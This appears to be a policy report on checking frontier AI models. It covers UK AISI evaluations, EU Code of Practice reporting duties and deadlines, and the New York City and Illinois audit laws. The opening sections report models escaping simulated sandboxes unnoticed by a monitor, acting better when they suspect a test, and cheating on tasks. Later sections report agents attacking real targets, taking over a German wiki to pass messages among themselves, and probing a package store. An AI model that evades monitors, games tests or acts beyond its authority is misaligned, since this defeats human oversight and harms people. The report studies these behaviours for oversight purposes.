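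AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 per cent of the runs where it tried, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

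AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model chooses to behave rather than what it can do. This is the most awkward result for AISI's own work. A model can consider the possibility without believing it, and may behave the same either way. But if suspicion does improve its behaviour, a good result mainly shows how the model acts when it thinks someone is checking.

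Suppose, for illustration, that a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the tasks it takes to be real and in 1 per cent of those it suspects are tests. If it suspects 96 per cent of the test tasks, testers will see misbehaviour in about 1.4 per cent of them, roughly a seventh of the rate in real use.

More runs would do little to solve this. In a series of 300 clean runs, the model would have raised the possibility of a test in all but about 12. Those 12 alone would show only that the failure rate is below about 22 per cent, whereas 300 would normally show that it is below about 1 per cent. The 12 may also be unusual in other ways, and the model may have suspected a test without writing so.

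The effect of test awareness on a model's behaviour therefore matters more than how often the model suspects it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic reports the frequency but says little about the effect. Anthropic found that awareness of a test was connected to a choice the model made in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. AISI's 96 per cent measures something different, because AISI counted cases in which the model merely considered that it might be in a test.

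Testers can estimate the effect by running the same task with and without a hint that it is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, also on LessWrong, peralice (2026) added one line telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the share for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that an alignment test that is reliable for one model could be unreliable for the next.

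AISI's investigation of the July incident led to advice on how to read such tests. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

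They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it believes it is in a simulation. The advice is sound because the model in July was wrong about its surroundings, and a real maintainer received the malicious code. It means that good behaviour carries less weight than bad behaviour when the model may have recognised the test.

AISI also wants better monitoring of models in use, where models have fewer cues that the situation is artificial. But its findings on hidden reasoning show that monitoring is also becoming less reliable. In November, the Institute told the Prime Minister that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

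### Access that developers can withdraw

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In 2024, a parliamentary committee reported that some developers had not given AISI access to models before release, and called on the next government to name any that had refused (Rowe, in *MPs on AI*). By November 2024, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all worked with AISI on tests. Two years later, Cavanaugh and Camilleri warned that AISI's access was again under threat.

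In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praises AISI's work but points out that it is "not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or that a company will disclose an incident. It also does not settle what happens when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

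The committee identifies ten gaps in British rules and makes recommendations on each. The gaps include the lack of a statutory power to obtain access to models, independent checks of safety claims, compulsory incident reports, and a power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee also says the UK may need to place a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. It believes a government that answers to Parliament should decide what level of risk is acceptable.

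A right of access would protect AISI against a developer that stopped cooperating, but it might not secure everything the Institute needs for a good test. AISI wants a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch off safeguards and train the model further, and regular discussions with the developer's testers. A law could require a company to hand over a model and its documents, but it would be harder to make the company's engineers share what they know about bringing out the model's full capabilities.

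Access would also leave the release decision with the company. AISI has never certified a model as safe and argues that the science is too immature for it to do so. A regulator with power to halt a release would have to act on evidence that AISI considers incomplete, so Parliament would need to decide who bears the burden of proof, which the safety-case approach places on the developer.

In 2024, Ilott and Leung wrote that the government intended to put AISI on a statutory footing. By October 2026, ministers were still struggling to agree how far new rules should go and which risks they should cover (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026). In early December, the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests, arguing that Britain could lose access to technology developed abroad if it acted alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists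 mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

The committee accepts part of this argument, noting that most leading developers are based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. A company that disliked the law could delay its British release. The number that would do so is uncertain and depends on how much they value British customers and AISI's help in finding flaws. The present arrangement has a similar weakness, because a developer can already withhold a model from AISI and still sell it in Britain.

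Prime Minister Andy Burnham is seeking an international agreement instead, and wants the G20 countries to reach one in 2027. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the agreement's central principle is human control over AI systems. An agreement among the main countries would answer Reynolds's objection, but until it took effect, AISI would have to keep relying on goodwill.

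### The American counterpart

The United States founded its own AI Safety Institute at almost the same time, within the standards agency NIST. The two institutes agreed to work together in April 2024 and soon carried out several joint tests, though neither could compel a developer to take part.

The American institute began with far less money than AISI and could not hire on the same scale. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, when AISI's budget was already several times as large. Its first director left in February 2025, shortly after Donald Trump returned to office.

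In June 2025, the US Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its mandate. The centre became the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing, focused on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The department also told it to assess foreign AI systems and to guard against foreign regulation that would burden American companies. This last task helps explain Reynolds's caution, since a British testing law would fall mainly on American developers.

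AISI also dropped the word "safety" from its name that year, but its work has been more continuous. A Conservative government founded it, and Labour has kept it since 2024, including through a change of prime minister. Leung, who helped to build the first tests, became AISI's Vice-Chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Until Parliament gives AISI a statutory footing, a future government could rewrite its mandate as quickly as the Commerce Department rewrote the American centre's.

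## The EU Code of Practice and its duty to update safety reports

The European Union has legal powers over AI developers that AISI lacks. Its AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, and puts extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm linked to the most advanced abilities. The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computation.

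Under Article 55, these companies must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and other attacks, and report serious incidents. The Act gives little detail on how to do this. It requires companies to report incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The duties have applied since August 2025.

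The safety and security chapter of the July 2025 Code of Practice details one way to comply with Article 55. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance in another way. Samwald, Bengio and the other independent experts who led the drafting state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

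The first signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

For the first year, the European Commission could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office does this work.

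### From the framework to the first Model Report

The measure numbers below come from the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Code's text. A signatory starts by writing a safety framework (Measure 1.1). In it, the signatory defines measurable tiers of risk, specifies the safeguards for each tier, and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

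The framework also specifies when the company will run lighter tests, such as automated ones, during development and use (Measure 1.2). A company might run them after a set time, at a given amount of training computation, or when it gives the model a new tool. These tests do not have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations.

Before release, the company carries out a full assessment, in which it identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It may reuse parts of an earlier assessment that still apply. The decision must include a safety margin in case the tests did not bring out the model's full capabilities, the model later improves or people get around the safeguards (Measure 4.1). The company may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable (Measure 4.2), though it writes the criteria itself.

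The company then explains its decision in a Model Report, which it must give the AI Office by the day of release (Measure 7.7). The company may redact this copy only where national security law requires it. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it submits an interim version with the main reasoning without delay.

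The report must contain all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Under Measure 7.2, it must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the company's case for release would no longer hold. These conditions determine when the report needs updating. Barrett and colleagues found no such conditions in Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming.

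### When a Model Report needs updating

A company must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for release (Measure 7.6). For example, one of the listed conditions may have occurred, the model's abilities, tools or uses may have changed, or a new testing method may show that the old results were too reassuring.

A serious incident or near miss is also a ground for an update, even if it involved only a similar model. The Code defines a similar model broadly enough to include a competitor's, so an incident at one company could oblige others to re-examine their evidence. Anthropic chose to re-examine its own after OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026.

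If the company deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before customers get the changed model. For other events, the Code requires only that the update be made "within a reasonable amount of time".

Companies must also send an updated report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. They are exempt if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed since the last report, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The first exemption applies even if the evidence about an unchanged model has gone out of date. Better elicitation is a separate ground for an update, but someone has to notice it, whereas a fixed date would require the company to check for it.

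The third exemption resembles the argument that a new version is no worse than the old one. The company must foresee no materially different route to harm, the model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks of ability, and there must be no *known* differences that would materially increase the risk (Appendix 2.2). The last condition is easier to meet for a company that has tested little, because it will know of few differences. A model released before the Code was published can also serve as the reference without ever having had a full assessment under the Code, provided the company knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

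After release, companies must monitor how people use the model and what it can do, such as through user feedback, incident forms and payments to people who find flaws (Measure 3.5). Unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer, they must also give independent evaluators free access to its most capable version, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. METR had no such protection in its October review of Anthropic's Risk Report, although that work involved confidential documents rather than tests of a released model.

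The company also needs to review the framework itself at least every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it (Measure 1.3). It checks whether its methods still suit its models and whether it has followed them, and records each failure to follow them and the reason.

### Who is responsible, and for how long

Measure 8.1 divides responsibility in much the same way as the Three Lines Model, which Gomez and colleagues apply to AI developers. A company can choose its own arrangement, but under the Code it is presumed to comply if it follows the one in Measure 8.1.

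| Responsibility | Who holds it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body | Oversees how the company manages risk |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products | Manage the risks and the response to incidents |
| Support and monitoring | At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer | Must not also run research or products |
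| Assurance | For example, a chief audit executive | Reports to the board or independent body, with support from internal audit or an equivalent |

The board and executives must make sure these people get enough staff, money, information and computing power (Measure 8.2). Small companies may use simpler arrangements.

Evaluation teams need technical skill and knowledge of the particular risk. The Code's suggested signs of this expertise are a doctorate, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years of relevant work (Appendix 3.4). The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, which is longer than AISI allows for its first two tiers of testing.

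Outside evaluators must also take part in the full assessment, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer, or the company has searched early and found nobody qualified (Appendix 3.5). A company that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. Since few people can do this work, companies may use this exception often. The evaluators must be independent of the company in their finances, operations and management.

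Companies must keep their descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least ten years after release (Measure 10.1). They must keep incident records for at least five years (Measure 9.4). A similar rule would have made it easier for Facchini to repeat the 2025 audit.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The time allowed for a first report depends on the harm (Measure 9.3).

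| What the model directly or indirectly led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must analyse the root cause and describe any safeguards that failed.

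The drafters explain that companies cannot wait until after an incident to gather this information, because by then it may be scattered, overwritten or lost. The scattered warnings at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in support this concern. A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident also gives it little incentive to look hard for incidents, unless someone enforces the monitoring duties.

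### A model released in January, updated in April and involved in an incident in May

Suppose a signatory releases its most capable model on 18 January 2027. In April it adds a tool that lets the model run programs on other computers, which materially changes what it can do. On 12 May the signatory learns that criminals have used the model in a serious cyberattack, and it resolves the incident on 1 July. If we ignore public holidays, the Code sets these dates.

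| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | Final approval of the framework, at least two weeks before release; the AI Office gets a full copy within five business days |
| 18 January | Full assessment complete and Model Report with the AI Office (8 February at the latest if the Office accepts an interim report) |
| Before the April release of the tool | New full assessment and updated Model Report; the AI Office gets it within five business days of approval |
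| 17 May | First incident report, five days after the company learned of the model's involvement |
| 14 June | Progress report, if the first report went in on 17 May |
| No fixed date | A further assessment and Model Report update, if the attack undermines the case for release |
| 30 August | Final incident report |
| Mid-October | Six-monthly update, if the last one was in April and no exception applies |
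| 18 January 2028 | Framework assessment, unless the incident required one earlier |

If the attack had caused serious and irreversible disruption to a power grid, the first report would have been due on 14 May. The company must keep its description of the model until at least January 2037.

The May incident shows a weakness in the schedule. The AI Office learns about the attack within days, but the company has no fixed deadline for revising its argument that the model is safe to sell. If it revises the report in June, the next six-monthly update moves to December. If it decides that the attack did not undermine its argument, the Office may have to wait until October for the company's next full account of the risks.

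### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

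Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and a fine if it still does not answer.

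Serious incidents have tested the rules more than routine reports have. OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in. In early September, researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a disused German wiki in the spring and written about 18,000 posts there, partly to pass messages to one another. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), a Commission spokesman said on 7 September that OpenAI had sent an incident report.

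The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* adds that the Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI acted without undue delay. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident at all. The Commission spokesman's statement is probably better evidence, because the Commission would have received the report.

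Euractiv's article mainly covered a third incident. Independent researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public store of software packages, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. The Commission confirmed it had received no formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. If OpenAI is right, the incident may not have been serious enough to report.

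In the wiki case, agents had acted in ways nobody intended, but nobody had shown that they caused measurable harm. Such events can still be useful warnings, as the agents' message board at OpenAI was. The Code asks companies to take near misses into account, but Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that it sets no deadline for reporting this kind of event.

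It is also unclear how far the Act covers unreleased models. The Next Web reads Article 55 as applying only once a model is on the market, and most of the Hugging Face activity came from an internal research model. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that unreleased models may still fall under the Act. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) considers the Hugging Face incident reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Signatories to the Code have promised to track incidents throughout a model's life, including development, but the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the law to companies that have not signed it.

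Despite the dispute, the Commission was investigating the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing the same story, reports that the AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. In November, the Commission asked both companies for more. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) lists questions about the number of incidents, where they affected the EU, what the companies had changed since, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. Several of these resemble the questions members of Congress put to Anthropic, but the Commission can fine a company that does not answer.

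All the enforcement steps known by late November were requests for information. Companies submit Model Reports to the AI Office in confidence, so the public cannot tell which companies have delivered them on time or updated them when they should have.

### The AI Office's capacity to read the reports

The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most of the safety unit have technical backgrounds. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people in late July.

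In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting called for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the whole Act. They praised AISI for travelling to California to recruit researchers and for paying well above normal government rates. They also warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following frontier AI developments, because staff constantly faced urgent deadlines. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

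The drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. If ten companies each released three models covered by those duties a year and updated each report once, the Office would receive 60 reports a year, more than one a week. At the length of Anthropic's August Risk Report, that would be about 11,000 pages, not counting incident reports or answers to requests. Forty people could read them, but they would have little time to rerun tests or question engineers. The drafters also expected hundreds of models to pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years unless the Commission narrowed the group.

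### Vague duties and confidential reports

Many of the Code's duties depend on words such as "appropriate" and "adequate". A company chooses its own risk tiers, its own trigger points and, within limits, its own outside evaluators. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, complains that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. Its signatories include the Future Society, a policy group, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell.

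The drafters answer that methods for testing these models are still developing, so a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date. They want companies to use the best methods available at the time, match their effort to the risk, and read unclear passages in light of the Code's purpose. This argument is convincing for test methods, since models would outgrow a legally fixed benchmark just as they outgrew METR's task sets, but it is less convincing for dates, because the Code could set a deadline for revising a Model Report after a serious incident without waiting for better science.

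The Commission can also clarify the wording without rewriting the Code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study from October, gives companies priorities for the organisational duties and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1, which it describes as most in need of clarification. The study came out 15 months after the Code, although the Code's drafters had wanted such guidance continuously. They had also suggested reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases.

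Confidentiality has a stronger justification, because a full report may describe weak safeguards or trade secrets. Companies have to publish summaries only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk (Measure 10.2). The AI Office sees a nearly unredacted text, whereas readers of Anthropic's voluntary Risk Reports have to rely on the company's choice of redactions. But this leaves most of the criticism to one small office. METR and Mowshowitz found weaknesses in Anthropic's reports because they could read at least part of them, and they cannot do the same for a Model Report that is not published.

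The open letter asks the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, including their test results. The AI Office could already make a modest start under Measure 7.3 of the Code, which lets it ask for a larger random sample of a test's inputs and outputs. Its staff could score the sample themselves and compare their results with the company's.

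## Annual audit laws in New York City and Illinois

A government can leave much of this checking to private auditors. Since 2023, New York City has let employers use automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested the tools for bias within the past year. From 2028, Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest AI developers. Only the New York City law has been in force long enough for researchers and state officials to examine its results.

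### What a New York bias audit measures

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that scores, ranks or sorts applicants for jobs or promotions. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

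The main result of the audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 60 men and 40 women apply for a job, and the tool picks 24 of the men and 12 of the women for interview. The selection rates are 40 and 30 per cent, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Auditors must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. They do not have to test for bias against older or disabled applicants.

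If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This may reveal little about who gets an interview. For example, if 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 of the men and 48 of the women score above the median, the impact ratio for women is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 14 men and 6 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43, but the law does not require the employer to publish that figure.

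Applicants who do not state their sex or race make the results less certain. The auditor reports how many there are and leaves them out of the calculation. Suppose 20 more people had applied in the first example without stating their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, counting them would lower the ratio for women from 0.75 to 0.5. If the tool selected them all, women would be selected at a higher rate than men.

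*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) applied similar reasoning to 116 published audits, 83 per cent of which lacked information about some applicants. In the worst case, 70 per cent of the impact ratios examined could have been below 0.8. If the applicants with missing information came from the same mix of groups as the others, the share was 28 per cent.

Each employer decides whether the law applies to its tool. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score 40 per cent of the weight and two other factors 30 per cent each needs an audit. If it gives all three equal weight and does not let the score overrule the other two, it can use the same tool without an audit.

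### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to find out how many employers had published audits. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. The researchers checked the students' findings and asked employers about anything the search had missed.

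The study found audits from 18 of the 391 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers that had openings in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. The sample came mostly from companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so it represents office jobs better than shop or warehouse work.

The 95 per cent of employers for which the students found no audit did not necessarily break the law. Some probably used no such tool or had decided that the law did not cover theirs, and others may have posted an audit where the students could not find it. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds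 no audit cannot tell whether the employer should have had one.

Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published by early November 2024. They found 116 audits, which came from only 44 reports. About 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit.

The researchers also checked whether employers renewed their audits. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools. Several of the renewed reports seemed to use data from the same period as the previous year's, so they had a new date but no new evidence about how the tool was performing. Reports often lacked a version number, which made it hard to tell whether the tool had changed. Some employers and auditors posted the new report at the old web address, so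 the previous one disappeared.

### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read policies and records, and made test complaints to 311, the city's information line. They also re-examined 32 companies whose published audits the department had already checked.

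Three quarters of the test calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department had found one problem among the 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and how companies had posted the results.

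The department had chosen the 32 companies from lists of employers known to have published audits. The Comptroller's figure therefore shows that the department checked these audits poorly, but it cannot show how many other employers failed to publish a required audit.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and relied mainly on complaints because of limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, monitor whether companies renewed their audits and ask the city's technology office for help, which it had seldom done. But it declined to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement. Their account agrees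 with DLA Piper's on the main findings, however.

### Why the yearly audits achieved so little

Requiring more frequent audits would not have helped much, because an employer that had decided the law did not apply to it could have ignored a quarterly deadline as easily as a yearly one. The city also had no list of employers that used hiring tools, so it could not tell which ones had missed an audit.

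Relying on complaints made this worse, because applicants seldom know which software an employer uses or how much weight it gives the result. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) notes that the department received very few complaints. Wright and colleagues thought the law did not let the department investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department could look for violations without waiting for a complaint.

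Employers also had no duty to act on a bad result. The city's rules include a worked example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" and produces an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer that published those figures could keep using the tool without breaking this law. Separate laws prohibit discrimination, and other agencies enforce them.

As a result, publishing an audit with bad results could be riskier than publishing nothing. Rejected applicants could use the figures in a discrimination case, which might cost an employer far more than the city's fines. Wright and colleagues calculate that even the theoretical maximum fine for a year of daily violations is $547,500. Auditors interviewed for a related study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Some employers did publish bad figures, however, and 53 per cent of the audits that Gerchick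 and colleagues collected contained at least one ratio below 0.8.

The law did create a market for auditors, and one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using the tools the law covers for jobs in New York. Stopping may not have reduced discrimination, because the people who now make the decisions may be more biased than the software, and no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for human decisions.

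From October 2027, employers in Connecticut must tell applicants about their hiring tools but need not commission audits. Courts there may consider evidence of bias testing when deciding discrimination claims, which gives employers a reason to test and keep the results.

### What Illinois will require from 2028

Illinois passed its audit law, SB 315, to deal with catastrophic risks from AI, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The audit duty applies to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, such a developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor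 every year.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with one section of the law. That section covers the framework, the reports that accompany new models, and regular summaries to the state about risks from internal use. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A separate section covers the reporting of serious incidents.

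What the audits cover will depend largely on how auditors read this duty. To check for misleading statements, they would have to compare a company's public claims with its internal evidence, much as METR did with Anthropic's Risk Reports. The law firm Wilson Sonsini summarises the audit more narrowly, as a check on the law's framework requirements. On that reading, an auditor could concentrate on whether the company has a proper framework and follows it.

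The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. The auditor does not have to report whether the company's models are safe, so a developer that commits to little in its framework will find the audit easier to pass.

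The law requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and experience of employing or hiring experts in the safety of advanced models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit, but the fee may not depend on the result.

Auditors must receive all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require them to read the material on its premises and may forbid notes and copies. The audit provisions do not mention interviews. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, considers access to people more important than access to documents. He thinks an auditor can achieve no more with a million documents than with none.

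Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audit applies only to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, so the penalty for a first violation cannot exceed 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, whereas the EU can fine AI developers up to 3 per cent.

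### Whether Illinois avoids New York's mistakes

Illinois has largely solved the problem of scope. Its law sets numerical thresholds, and from 2027 large developers must register with the state every year. The state will have a list of companies that should have an audit, so a missing report will be easy to notice. A developer might still dispute how much computing power it used, but it cannot avoid the law by claiming that its staff give the model's output little weight.

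Developers keep more discretion over the substance. They write their own frameworks and explain how they decide when a modified model needs a new public report. If an audit finds that a company broke a commitment in its framework, the company could rewrite that commitment, provided it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Readers would then face the same difficulty as with Anthropic's revised thresholds.

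Illinois does not have to wait for complaints, because it receives the audit reports automatically. But someone will have to read them critically. New York City's department had 32 published audits to check and found only one problem. Illinois will charge large developers fees to cover its administrative costs, which could help pay for the expertise needed to review the reports.

A bad audit finding also has greater legal consequences in Illinois than in New York City. Illinois law requires developers to follow their frameworks, so an auditor who reports a serious departure from one gives the attorney general evidence of a violation. However, the audit provisions do not require developers to accept the auditor's recommendations, and they set no deadline for fixing a problem or finishing the audit. Because the duty to follow a framework begins on the same day as the audit duty, no auditor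 will be able to examine a full year of compliance before 2029.

California and New York State have similar laws for advanced AI, but neither requires an independent audit. Both require developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

| | California (SB 53) | New York State (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
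| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study of California's law led by Scott Singer, defends this kind of approach. It argues that AI changes so quickly that detailed rules may soon be wrong, but that waiting for better evidence could expose people to serious harm. California therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence, and gives public bodies a role in verifying it. The study concludes that the state still needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Illinois has gone further by making developers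 pay for an outside check, but it will need many of the same experts in evaluating AI.

### Matching each check to what it covers

A yearly audit is better suited to the parts of a developer's work that change slowly. The rules about who can block a release may stay the same for years, but an engineer can switch off a filter in minutes. Brundage and colleagues, whose proposal for frontier AI auditing is described at the start, would therefore schedule each check by how quickly its subject changes and use automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest.

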